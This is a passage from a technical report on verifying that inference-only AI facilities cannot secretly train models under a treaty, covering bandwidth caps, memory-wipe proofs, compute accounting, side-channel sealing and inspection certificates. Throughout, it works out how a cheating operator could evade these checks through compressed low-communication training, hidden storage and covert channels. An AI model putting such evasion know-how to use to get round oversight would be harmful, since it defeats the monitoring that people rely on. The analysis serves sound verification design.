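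A treaty could instead forbid anyone to use output from an inference-only facility in a training run. Measurements at the facility couldn't show whether anyone broke this rule, because it covers what happens to the output afterwards. Inspectors would have to examine the data at every site where training is still legal, and rely on intelligence agencies and whistle-blowers to find sites that train illegally.

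## Whether training can adapt to slow links

Network limits work only as long as training needs far more communication than inference. Researchers have been narrowing that gap for years, mostly to let companies train one model across distant data centres or volunteers train one over the internet. An operator could use the same methods to train across capped pods. The methods matter most for the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, because reinforcement learning is mostly inference and already needs less communication.

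### Local steps and rare exchanges

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, whose name is short for distributed low-communication training. Every pod holds a complete copy of the model and its own share of the text. One round goes like this:

1. All the pods start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each pod trains alone for H ordinary steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
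3. Each pod sends out the difference between its starting and final weights.
4. A server averages the differences from all M pods: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ).
5. A second optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every pod starts the next round from the result.

If H is 500, the pods exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight copies of a model with 150 million weights. The resulting model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

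Those models were tiny. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 10 billion weights, exchanging updates between copies every 30 steps. Compared with ordinary training, the loss (average prediction error) of a model with 2.4 billion weights was 0.1% lower with two copies, 0.3% higher with four and 1.1% higher with eight. For a model with 35 million weights, it was 3.9% higher with eight copies. The increase in loss shrinks as models grow, which helps someone trying to cheat, but it rises with the number of copies, and a large facility would have thousands.

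Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training with eight copies of the model carries a penalty equivalent to needing 1.5 times as much computing. A naive extrapolation gives six times as much for 10,000 copies. The same extrapolation gives about 4.7 times as much for a facility with 200,000 GPUs in 2,800 racks, if each rack held one copy.

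### Smoother and smaller updates

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because each pod sends its whole update at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lowers the peak by splitting the model into fragments, which the pods exchange one at a time while they keep training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method that also lets groups of chips drop out and rejoin without stopping the others. So a verifier who shut down a few pods at random would not halt such a run. With eight groups, the results matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights.

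*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) presents SparseLoCo, a method that shrinks the updates themselves. It divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the largest few from each block, rounded to two bits. Each pod adds what it didn't send to its next update, so small changes can build up until they are large enough to send.

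In a matched test on a model with 512 million weights, eight copies sent about 3% of the numbers every 15 steps. Each copy sent about 900 times less data than in ordinary training, and the loss was 2.70 instead of 2.69. When the copies sent less than 1% of the numbers, the loss rose to 2.79. By Charles and colleagues' scaling law, ordinary training could reach 2.79 with roughly half the computing.

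### Tests between real machines

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their two servers, training Llama 3.1 8B with the servers exchanging data every 500 steps. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But the data moved in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which stood out clearly from the 10 kilobytes per second of text inference.

A more careful cheat would spread the traffic out. The ordinary run sent about 2 gigabytes per second, so its 10 terabytes took roughly 80 minutes. Spread over the same period, 100 gigabytes would average 20 megabytes per second, still 20 times the proposed cap. SparseLoCo's compression could reduce that rate to 0.1–0.3 megabytes per second, which is below the cap and the hourly alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test this combination, and they say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with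 much less traffic than theirs.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on compression. Volunteers trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. An average of 16.9 copies of the model, and at most 20, contributed to each update. Each copy ran on at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. It trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results with the other copies, so communication over slow links took only about 5% of the time.

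Each server sent 64 numbers from every block of 4,096, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per block, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send the whole block at 32-bit precision. Each server sent about 2,200 times less data than if it had sent 16-bit gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart's guess that a cheat might manage a 10,000-fold reduction therefore no longer looks far-fetched.

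The uploads ran at up to 110 megabits (14 megabytes) per second, not far above a cap of 10 megabytes per second. But the delay would matter more for a rack of 72 GPUs. The rack would finish the 30 steps in a little over two minutes, so a 70-second exchange would take up about a third of its time.

It is less clear how well the model performed for the computing spent on it. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after conventional training on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues concede that these comparisons are "not fully controlled". Llama 2 dates from 2023, and nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single cluster for comparison.

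The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the amount at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. It was the largest of its kind when the paper appeared in March 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. In December 2025 Epoch AI also found that frontier runs were about a thousand times larger than decentralised ones, but that decentralised runs were growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five and a half years.

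These records are poor evidence of what a state could do with capped pods. Volunteers and start-ups have few chips, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to hold them back more than bandwidth does. A state with a large data centre would already have the chips.

### A trillion weights at 10 megabytes per second

A commentary on Plan A applies the Covenant figures to a model with a trillion weights, under a cap of 10 megabytes per second for each rack. The compressed update would be

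10^12 × 4 bytes / 146 ≈ 27 gigabytes,

which takes 46 minutes to send, or about 50 in the commentary's rounding. If a step takes ten seconds, the rack computes for five minutes and then spends about 50 minutes sending, so training is about ten times slower. In general, the slowdown factor is

1 + U / (B × H × t)

where U is the size of the update, B the cap, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the length of a step. The table gives the results for several of the proposed caps.

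| Cap per second | Time to send one update | Slowdown with an exchange every 30 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB | 3.2 days | 910 | 56 |
| 1 MB | 7.6 hours | 92 | 6.5 |
| 10 MB | 46 minutes | 10 | 1.5 |
| 125 MB | 3.6 minutes | 1.7 | 1.04 |

The last column combines the interval from the first DiLoCo experiments with SparseLoCo's compression. Nobody seems to have shown that this combination works for a large model. If it does, a cap of 10 megabytes per second would hardly slow training.

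However, the calculation leaves out incoming data. In the Covenant run, every server also downloaded the other servers' updates. With 20 racks, each rack would have to download 19 updates, or about 520 gigabytes, which would take over 14 hours at 10 megabytes per second and make training about 170 times slower. A cheating operator could instead have one server merge the updates and send back a compressed result. But the merged update is harder to compress, because each rack's largest changes are in different places, and the Covenant run didn't use this method. A cap on incoming data could therefore matter more than a cap on outgoing data.

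### Why other estimates run to hundreds or thousands

Lucid Computing calculated that training would slow by a factor of 370 to 1,500 under a much looser cap of 125 megabytes per second. The results differ so much because the secret model in Lucid's calculation doesn't fit in a pod.

A modern rack has enough memory to train a model with a trillion weights, so it can work through many batches by itself and then send a single update. If the model uses 50 billion of its weights for each token and the rack sustains 7.2 × 10^16 operations per second, the rack trains on 72 million tokens in five minutes, and the 27-gigabyte update comes to about 380 bytes per token. In Lucid's example, each token causes 960 kilobytes of traffic between pods. Exchanging updates less often doesn't reduce this traffic, because it occurs within every training step.

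Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a different kind of cheat, one with many small hidden clusters linked over the internet. Each cluster has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, and the run has to finish within about two years. The simulator looked for the cheapest way to do the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training:

| Link speed | Clusters | Hardware cost |
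|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits (12.5 MB) | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits (3.75 MB) | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits (1.25 MB) | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 megabits per second, the hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster that could do the same job. At 10 megabits per second, it costs a further 90 times more, and the cheapest arrangement splits each copy of the model between two clusters.

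A rack of 72 GPUs has about ten times the computing power of one of these clusters. Relative to its computing power, a rack capped at 10 megabytes (80 megabits) per second would therefore have about as much bandwidth as a cluster on an 8-megabit link. That puts it nearer the bottom row than the second row, whose link speed is closest to the cap. However, the rack's larger memory and the smaller number of copies would both help the cheat. The simulator's results for thousands of clusters are also very uncertain, because it relies on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies.

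Rahman doesn't recommend bandwidth caps as a countermeasure, because the owner of a hidden cluster can buy a fast internet connection. This objection doesn't apply to a monitored facility, where inspectors can check the cables.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a broader warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the usefulness of network limits is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now manage with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That saving alone would not defeat a tight cap, because ordinary training uses far more than a hundred times as much bandwidth as inference. The danger comes from combining infrequent data exchanges with strong compression.

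### The limit on batch size

A cheat might also try to reduce the number of exchanges by training on a larger batch of text in each step, but increasing the batch beyond a point called the critical batch size helps little. A gradient calculated from a small batch is noisy, so doubling the batch gives a better direction and nearly halves the number of steps. Once the noise is small, more text barely changes the direction. Training still requires many steps in sequence, because the right direction for each step depends on the result of the previous one.

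An appendix that Claude wrote for *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates this limit by extrapolating from small models. It puts the critical batch size for a training run on 15 trillion tokens at about 118 million tokens, so the run needs at least 127,000 steps. If the racks had to send a 27-gigabyte update after every step at 10 megabytes per second, sending the updates alone would take 11 years.

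Local steps avoid part of this problem, because the racks don't wait for one another. But steps that many racks take in parallel achieve less than the same number taken in sequence. In the example above, each rack trains on 2.4 million tokens in a ten-second step. About 50 racks would together reach the critical batch size, and 2,800 racks would exceed it 57-fold, so much of their work would be redundant. The racks could use smaller batches and take about 1,700 short steps between exchanges instead of 30 long ones, but their copies of the model would then drift further apart, and averaging them would give a less useful update.

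How much computing a large facility would waste this way is very uncertain. Epoch AI's rule suggests that 2,800 racks would need 4.7 times as much computing as ordinary training, which would turn the tenfold slowdown into roughly a 50-fold one. If the critical batch size applies in full, the total slowdown could be several hundredfold. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, which is evidence for the lower figure. The estimate of 118 million tokens also extrapolates about a hundredfold beyond its data.

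### Better methods, and a test that would settle the matter

Methods for training over slow links are improving quickly. In the simulator, Rahman originally assumed that a cheat could compress updates 16-fold, then raised this to 150-fold after the Covenant run.

Clymer sees no fundamental reason why training must need more communication than inference, and thinks powerful AI systems could find new methods quickly. One possibility is to train separate parts of a model on different subjects and rarely merge them. Clymer cites work in which each part trained for about 10,000 H100-hours before merging, which would take a rack of 100 GPUs about four days. In that time, a link capped at 10 megabytes per second could carry 3.5 terabytes, more than enough for a trillion weights at two bytes each. If this worked for a leading model, the cap would barely slow training. But the model might lose some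 of the benefit of learning many subjects together.

Clymer also suggests that an update could in principle be as small as the text it was computed from, since anyone with the same model and text can recalculate it. This is true but doesn't help a cheat much by itself, because a rack that received only the text would have to repeat the computation.

Researchers could settle how well current methods work by training a model of nearly frontier size across hundreds or thousands of pods, with a real cap in both directions. They would also train the same model on the same text in an ordinary cluster, then compare how many accelerator-hours each run needed to reach the same loss. No existing test meets all these conditions. Charles and colleagues included matched runs but used no more than eight copies of the model, while Lidin and colleagues trained a much larger model without a matched run. Douillard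 and colleagues tried 64 copies, but of a model with only 150 million weights.

A cheaper first test would keep the model at a few billion weights and increase the number of copies from eight to a thousand, which could show whether the penalty grows as slowly as Epoch AI's rule predicts. The full experiment would be expensive and would develop the methods that a cheat needs. Governments might therefore want to publish the measured slowdown but keep the training recipe secret.

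## Whether hidden memory and hidden channels can be kept small

Low-communication training works only if each rack keeps a copy of the secret model between exchanges. If inspectors could periodically erase the racks' memory, they would destroy those copies. The operator would then have to reload the model through the capped link after every wipe, hide it in storage that the wipe doesn't reach, or smuggle it in over an unmonitored channel, such as a radio.

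### Why a rack's memory matters

The contents of a rack's memory matter because, in practice, a verifier can't confirm that every byte leaving the rack belongs to an honest answer. Replay covers only a sample of answers, and checks that accept near matches leave room for hidden messages. A rack can also train a model on its own for months and send out only the finished model, but wiping its memory limits how much work it can build up.

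With daily wipes, a rack of 72 accelerators that each sustain 10^15 operations per second could do about 6 × 10^21 FLOP between wipes, just below the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft would require approval. To continue training after a wipe, the rack would have to reload its progress from outside. At 10 megabytes per second, loading a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes 19 hours, which leaves about five hours a day for training. If inspectors wiped the rack twice a day, the model would not finish loading before the next wipe.

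Compressing updates doesn't solve this problem for someone trying to cheat. Each update is small, but over a whole run the updates change nearly every weight, and a freshly wiped rack needs all those changes at once. Wipes are much less effective against small modifications, because a 1-gigabyte adapter could be reloaded in under two minutes.

### Proving that memory is full

A verifier can clear a machine's memory by making the machine fill it with specified data, which leaves no room for anything else. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure. It is useful because the verifier can't rely on the operator's software to report that it has deleted everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a version for AI servers and reports some early tests.

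The simplest method is to send the machine random numbers and ask for some of them back. But a rack's memory and disks hold about 500 terabytes, which would take almost three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link. The firm therefore has the machine generate the filler itself from a short seed. This opens a loophole, because the machine could keep the seed, leave its memory free, and calculate whichever values the verifier asks for. To close it, the values have to be slow to recompute:

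1. The verifier sends a fresh random seed.
2. The machine calculates a 32-byte value, called a label, for each place in its memory. Each label is a hash that depends on several earlier labels, so the machine has to calculate those first.
3. The machine writes the labels over whatever was there before.
4. The verifier asks for the labels at randomly chosen places.
5. The machine must answer within a time limit, and the verifier compares each answer with its own calculation.

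The label for place n is

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

where H is the hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier places, and ‖ means joining the data end to end. Labels near the start are easy to recompute, so the machine discards them and stores only the hard ones.

The proof is secure if

q < γ

where q is the number of hashes a cheat can calculate before the time limit, and γ is the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing label. On a server processor, Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes per second. With a limit of 1 millisecond for the round trip, q is 40,900. The method requires γ to be a power of two, so the firm chose the next one up, 65,536.

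Rebuilding a label would therefore take at least 1.6 milliseconds. The margin is thin, because a hidden chip that calculated hashes twice as fast would defeat the test. But the firm expects the real round trip to take much less than a millisecond, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds. A limit of 0.1 milliseconds would widen the margin to 16-fold.

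The verifier also has to issue enough challenges to detect a small amount of hidden memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a 1-gigabyte model hidden on a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. The model would take up about 0.005% of the rack's memory, and about 58,000 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing it. At a millisecond each, the challenges would take about a minute, and the answers would total less than 2 megabytes.

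A time limit of 1 millisecond doesn't stop a machine from fetching the right answer from another machine. Cankaya estimates that a fetch takes 1 to 2 microseconds over a fast network, compared with 70 to 200 nanoseconds from local memory. A timing device close to the server might detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a network. For now, inspectors would have to wipe all connected machines at the same time or disconnect each rack from the others during the test.

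### Amodo's tests

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. It wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory and an attached disk. The hardest part was working out which memory the program could overwrite without crashing the operating system. Operating systems hide the physical memory from ordinary programs and may move a program's data to disk. The wiping program therefore has to run inside the core of a stripped-down system, and the operator reinstalls the normal system afterwards.

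The firm then measured the method's speed on a server with H200 GPUs. Wiping 130 gibibytes of memory as a single block would take about 61 hours, because the machine would have to calculate more than 2,000 labels for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into small blocks reduces this extra calculation and lets many processor cores work in parallel. From these measurements, the firm estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes. All 18 trays in a rack could do this at once.

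The estimate corrects the first version of the post, which left out part of the requirement to keep only hard labels. It is also an extrapolation, because the GB200's ordinary processors have a different design from the one in the test server.

Disks take far longer to fill. The firm tested a 1-terabyte solid-state drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling the whole drive took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the drives are filled one at a time and are all as slow as the one tested. If they could sustain 4,000 megabytes per second, filling them one at a time would take only about an hour.

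The table shows how much of a facility's time each kind of wipe would use up.

| Frequency of wipes | Working memory only (43 minutes) | With disks (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.4% | 14% |
| Daily | 3% | 100% |
| Every four hours | 18% | impossible |
| Hourly | 72% | impossible |

Daily wipes of working memory look affordable. Wipes every few minutes, which Clymer wants, are out of reach with this method.

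Even a full wipe leaves some storage untouched. Solid-state drives keep spare capacity to replace worn-out cells, and the rest of the computer can't normally reach it. An operator that reprogrammed a drive's controller could hide data there. According to a commentary on Plan A, Amodo's figures imply that about 110 terabytes would remain unwiped in a full rack, enough to hold ten copies of DeepSeek-R1's training state.

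Amodo Design thinks a minimal operating system could reduce the unwiped memory outside the disks to less than 1 gibibyte. The firm still has to find out how much space the GPU drivers need and how to wipe the memory in network switches. According to *Fides*, an open-source program for testing verification methods, the firm graded memory wipes "uncertain" in its review of the engineering needed for Plan A.

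### Taking the disks out of the racks

A simple answer to the disk problem is to ban disks from the racks. A wipe would then take 43 minutes instead of a day, and the racks would have no spare disk capacity. After each wipe, the rack would reload a listed model within seconds from a trusted store outside, through the fast one-way channel that tight bandwidth caps already require.

The same channel could carry the filler. A GB200 rack has about 30 terabytes of working memory, which a 400-gigabit link could fill with random numbers in ten minutes. That is faster than generating labels inside the rack, and a machine can't recompute truly random numbers. Hourly wipes would then take about 17% of the rack's time instead of 72%. Nobody seems to have tested this on a rack, and the verifier would need equipment to supply random numbers that quickly.

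Operators would lose the conversation caches they keep on disk, and every wipe would erase the caches in working memory too.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had hidden storage in a rack. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, more than enough for DeepSeek-R1's weights. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of ways to seal off a data centre, suggests opening randomly chosen machines, comparing X-rays of their parts with a known good example, and taking a few apart completely. If the operator had rigged one rack in ten, inspectors who took apart ten racks and recognised every hidden part they saw would have a 65% chance of finding a rigged one. If it had rigged one in a hundred, their chance would be only 10%. 	Taking ten racks apart would destroy them, at a cost of about $40 million,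 or $4 million each. Inspectors would therefore have to use cheaper checks on most of the machines and complete teardowns mainly as a deterrent.

### Accounting for the whole machine

A wipe shows that a machine's memory held nothing secret at one moment. Between wipes, the operator can still use any spare capacity for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues describe limiting this through compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates the machines' total computing and how much of it the declared work explains. Clymer's threshold of 95% applies to this comparison. Proofs of memory and proofs of work would make the accounts more reliable by filling unused capacity with tasks the verifier can check.

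In a proof of memory, the machine fills any memory its declared work doesn't need with values that are slow to recompute, then answers random challenges about them. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* works out the simplest case, in which the machine should be idle. Each challenge requires a calculation that uses all the stored values, and the next arrives as soon as the machine answers. A machine that had freed some of its memory would have to recompute the missing values and would miss the deadline for answering.

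A cheater could try moving some of the values to disk, but an H100's link to its disk is about 300 times slower than its own memory. A cheater could also move part of the calculation to the CPU. The note's author is less sure the scheme can prevent this, and suggests using matrix multiplication for the challenges because GPUs have a bigger advantage over CPUs at it. The author had not checked whether the scheme works on an H100. A version for machines doing arbitrary work would depend on cryptography that is far too slow to use.

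An inference server is harder to check than an idle machine because its free memory changes constantly as conversations start and end. At the speed Amodo estimates for a GB200 tray, generating filler for the space left by one 300-megabyte conversation cache would occupy the whole tray for about half a second. The server would do little else if it had to repeat this after every conversation. The verifier could let some memory stay free, but the operator could then use it.

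Proofs of work test a GPU's arithmetic instead. In the version described in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, the verifier sends a seed and a timestamp, which the GPU uses to generate two random matrices. The GPU then does a series of multiplications sized to match the share of its capacity that the verifier wants to test. The verifier times the answer and checks it using random combinations of rows and columns, which takes little computation. A correct answer on time shows that the GPU spent that share of its capacity on the test.

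The difficulty is that generating text leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second but read only about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it must do about 300 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy. When it generates text, it uses each weight it reads for two operations per request in the batch. With one byte per weight and 64 requests, that is 128 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than half the time. Reading the conversation caches adds to the idle time.

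An honest server's declared work might therefore account for only 40% of its arithmetic capacity. To account for 95%, the operator would have to fill the gaps with pointless calculations that need very little memory. These would use electricity and probably slow the real work, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Cryptographers have designed cryptocurrency proofs of work that use matrix multiplications a machine has to do anyway, but these wouldn't account for the idle capacity.

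Scher and Thiergart point out another source of error. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, particularly in training, so they do more arithmetic than the task strictly requires. An operator could overstate the amount of repetition and use the difference for secret work.

Proofs of memory look more promising than proofs of work, because spare computing power is of little use without enough memory to hold a second model and its gradients.

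Power meters outside the chip could help with the accounts, since the operator's software can't falsify their readings. But the operator can still control how much power the chip draws. In one informal test, the AI model Claude Fable wrote a training program whose power draw roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. The program varied the size of the blocks in its matrix multiplications, which changed the power draw but not the result of the training.

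### Sealing the side channels

Network taps and bandwidth caps cover only the cables that inspectors know about. Data could also leave a pod by radio, as electrical signals in the power cables, or as sound in the air, the building or the cooling water. Engineers call these routes side channels. MIRI aims to keep them to a few kilobits per second rather than block them completely.

A formula called the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data that any such route can carry:

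C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the data rate in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency range, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The verifier can therefore lower the data rate by weakening the signal, adding noise, or both. To keep a radio channel that is 1 gigahertz wide below 1 kilobit per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some enclosures built for secret government work weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Racks of accelerators need large openings for air, water and cables, so the survey combines a cheaper enclosure with other measures.

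| Route | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Radio | a sheet-metal enclosure around the pod, metal sheets between racks, and a jammer and antenna inside |
| Power cables | filters that block high frequencies, with added noise at the low frequencies that still get through |
| Sound in air | the same metal sheets, and microphones |
| Sound in solids | air gaps between racks, and mounts that absorb vibration |
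| Cooling water | a transparent tank where the water falls through air, which breaks the path for sound, and an electrical connection to earth |
| Known optical fibres | a verifier's device that receives the light and sends the data on with its own laser |
| Hidden parts | inspections, X-rays and teardowns |
| Tunnels under the floor | a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if anyone drills into it |

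The verifier can still use the antenna to listen for the operator's signals when there is a jammer. It can switch the jammer off for brief, unpredictable moments, or it can subtract the jammer's noise from the recording, because it knows the noise pattern. The operator doesn't know the pattern, so the noise blocks the operator's signals.

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of their price. Most of the uncertainty is about the price of the power filters, which manufacturers now assemble largely by hand. Guards and teardowns would cost extra. The survey took three weeks and involved no prototype, so its list is a plausible starting point for engineers. People would need to attack a working version before a government could rely on it. If time is short, the survey recommends dealing first with power cables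 and radio, because ordinary hardware can leak information through them without any hidden parts.

### How much a small leak can carry

A few kilobits per second is too slow to move a large model. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights at 1 kilobit per second would take about 250 years. Compressing the weights 100-fold, well beyond the 16-fold that researchers have managed with little damage, would still only cut that to two and a half years. Pooling updates would be just as impractical, because the 27-gigabyte compressed update for a trillion-weight model would take about 16 months to send at 5 kilobits per second.

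These figures are for a single leak, and a large facility could have hundreds. Suppose a facility with 2,800 racks seals them in groups of eight, and each of the 350 groups leaks 5 kilobits per second. If every group held the same secret model and sent out a different part of it, together they would leak the whole model in 53 days. The building's outer walls therefore need protection as well.

Reinforcement learning could make better use of such leaks, because the attempts it needs are only text. A 16,000-token attempt is about 32 kilobytes and would take 51 seconds to send at 5 kilobits per second. Together, the 350 groups could leak about 590,000 attempts a day, enough for more than 140 training steps of the size that Jaghouar and colleagues used.

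The cheat would also have to get each new version of the model into the racks. The 62-gigabyte model in that run would take three years to enter through such a leak, but only 1.7 hours through a link capped at 10 megabytes per second, disguised as customers' prompts. Wiping the racks more often than every 1.7 hours would stop each new version from arriving in full. If each wipe took 43 minutes, an honest operator would lose at least 42% of the rack's time, compared with about 10% if it took ten minutes. Inspectors might also notice the disguised data, since each version would fill about five million average-sized prompts with meaningless text. A verifier who sampled one request in a million would expect to see about five of these prompts.

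A hidden channel that carries 1 kilobit per second can leak short secrets, including the results of small experiments run inside one rack. It could leak the encryption key for a set of weights, which is typically 256 bits long, in about a quarter of a second. Anyone who had already copied the encrypted weights could then decrypt them.

This matters most for the audit cluster, where the verifier's machines handle the operator's weights and customers' conversations. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the cluster could be serious, and asks for much stricter isolation than around the ordinary racks. The cluster might need only three racks, which would make it practical for both sides to guard it far more heavily than the rest of the building.

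## What a certificate would have to say, and how ready the engineering is

Inspectors could certify a set of measured limits, with an estimate of how much those limits slow training. A certificate declaring that a facility "cannot train" would be false, because no inspector can completely rule out hidden channels and low-communication training. Nobody seems to have published a draft of a certificate based on measured limits. The example below uses illustrative values for a facility with 200,000 GPUs in racks of 72.

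| Entry | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 2,778 racks, with the serial number of every accelerator | an inventory, and a random sample of opened racks |
| Largest permitted model | 1 trillion weights | the size of the registered files and the memory in each rack |
| Bandwidth cap | 10 megabytes per second per rack, each way | attempts to exceed it, and constant readings from a device the verifier trusts |
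| Slowdown factor | 10, for a trillion-weight model whose racks exchange updates every 30 steps | a red team's attempt to train on the site, compared with the same run in an ordinary cluster |
| Allowed models | hashes of 12 sets of weights and their inference code | replay of 3,000 random requests a day |
| Computation accounted for | at least 95% | declared work compared with capacity, proofs of memory, memory wipes |
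| Hidden channels | at most 5 kilobits per second for each group of eight racks | measurements of radio, power lines and sound |
| Expiry | after six months, or sooner if a better training method appears | a review of published methods |

Many agreements would need only some of these entries. A ban on models much larger than today's could rely on the entries on equipment, the cap and pod size. A ban on all training would also need the entries on allowed models, unexplained computation and hidden channels, because a rack can train a small model without sending anything out.

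Percentages can be misleading at a large facility. In a facility with 200,000 GPUs, accounting for 95% of the computation leaves the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs unexplained. If those GPUs formed one well-connected cluster and each sustained 10^15 operations per second, they would reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's proposed ban in about 28 hours. Only the cap keeps them from working as a single cluster, so the certificate should give the unexplained remainder as a number of accelerators and name the cap it depends on.

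The slowdown factor is the hardest entry to support because it depends on the best training method known. The cap in the table would slow the trillion-weight run by a factor of 84 with the 16-fold compression that Rahman's simulator originally assumed, but by only a factor of 10 with the 146-fold compression of the Covenant run. An inspector who certified 84 at the start of 2026 would have been wrong by a factor of eight by March, although nothing at the facility had changed. It would be safer to guarantee the cap, which inspectors can measure, and give the slowdown only as a dated estimate.

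Arms inspectors rarely face this problem. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the inspection protocols for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely apply. They estimate that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, which is why the example certificate expires after six months.

### Inspections, repairs and new models

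Before the facility opens, inspectors would compare its equipment with the inventory and trace its cables. They would need to open only a sample of the racks. If the operator had tampered with 1% of the racks, opening 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A $4 million rack that lasts four years loses about $2,700 of its value for each day it stands idle, so idling all 300 for a day would cost less than $1 million. Inspectors could find an undeclared network card this way, but they would probably miss a secretly redesigned chip. Cankaya therefore never trusts a chip made by the other side, even after an inspection.

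Cankaya's design relies heavily on watching the building. Cameras, sensors and guards would track who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, and whether anyone has disturbed the taps' cabling. Inspectors would check sensors, optical parts and seals at random, though the seals would serve only as extra evidence.

The red team would have to work on the real site, or an exact copy, for weeks. It would try to train a model under the cap, smuggle out data and keep a model hidden through a memory wipe. Lucid Computing's H100 testbed, where outsiders choose the attacks, is a good example to follow. But if no attack succeeded, that would show only that this team failed in the time it had.

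Operators also need to test whether inspectors can do their job without learning secrets. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test this. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, suggests in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that Britain hold similar mock inspections in AI data centres.

After that, inspectors would have to keep monitoring repairs. If 5% of the GPUs failed each year, which is only a guess, technicians would replace about 27 a day. On any of those visits, a technician could bring in altered hardware or take out a disk full of weights. The two sides could agree to keep spare parts in a locked store, let inspectors take samples from it, and destroy failed parts with both sides watching. There is a precedent for such long-term monitoring, since 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for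 thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

Adding a model to the list would require a new hash and an independent body to check the model's size and computing needs, and perhaps run safety tests on it. Someone would then have to decide whether to approve it. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A details how to make computing visible but has no actual decision procedures. Without such procedures, a government could stall a rival company's new model for commercial reasons. A deadline would help, with approval automatic unless inspectors can name a test that the model failed.

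The list should still change slowly, to keep reinforcement learning out. If it changed once a month, a run like the one Jaghouar and colleagues describe could use declared racks to generate attempts from only one in about 2,000 versions of its model.

Software changes more often than models do. A new version of the inference program can change the rounding, so the audit cluster would have to keep every old version for as long as the verifier may ask for a replay of work done with it. An urgent security fix can't wait for a monthly meeting, so the agreement could let the operator install it at once and declare its hash. Inspectors would then replay more requests than usual until they had reviewed the code.

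The certificate also has to say what happens when it expires. In Plan A's scenario, a site with 200,000 H100s would hold 0.1% of the world's computing power, as much as the most optimistic estimate for all hidden chips combined. If one such site kept running after its certificate expired, the unmonitored share would double under that estimate, so the machines should probably stop until inspectors return.

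### How quickly a site could return to training

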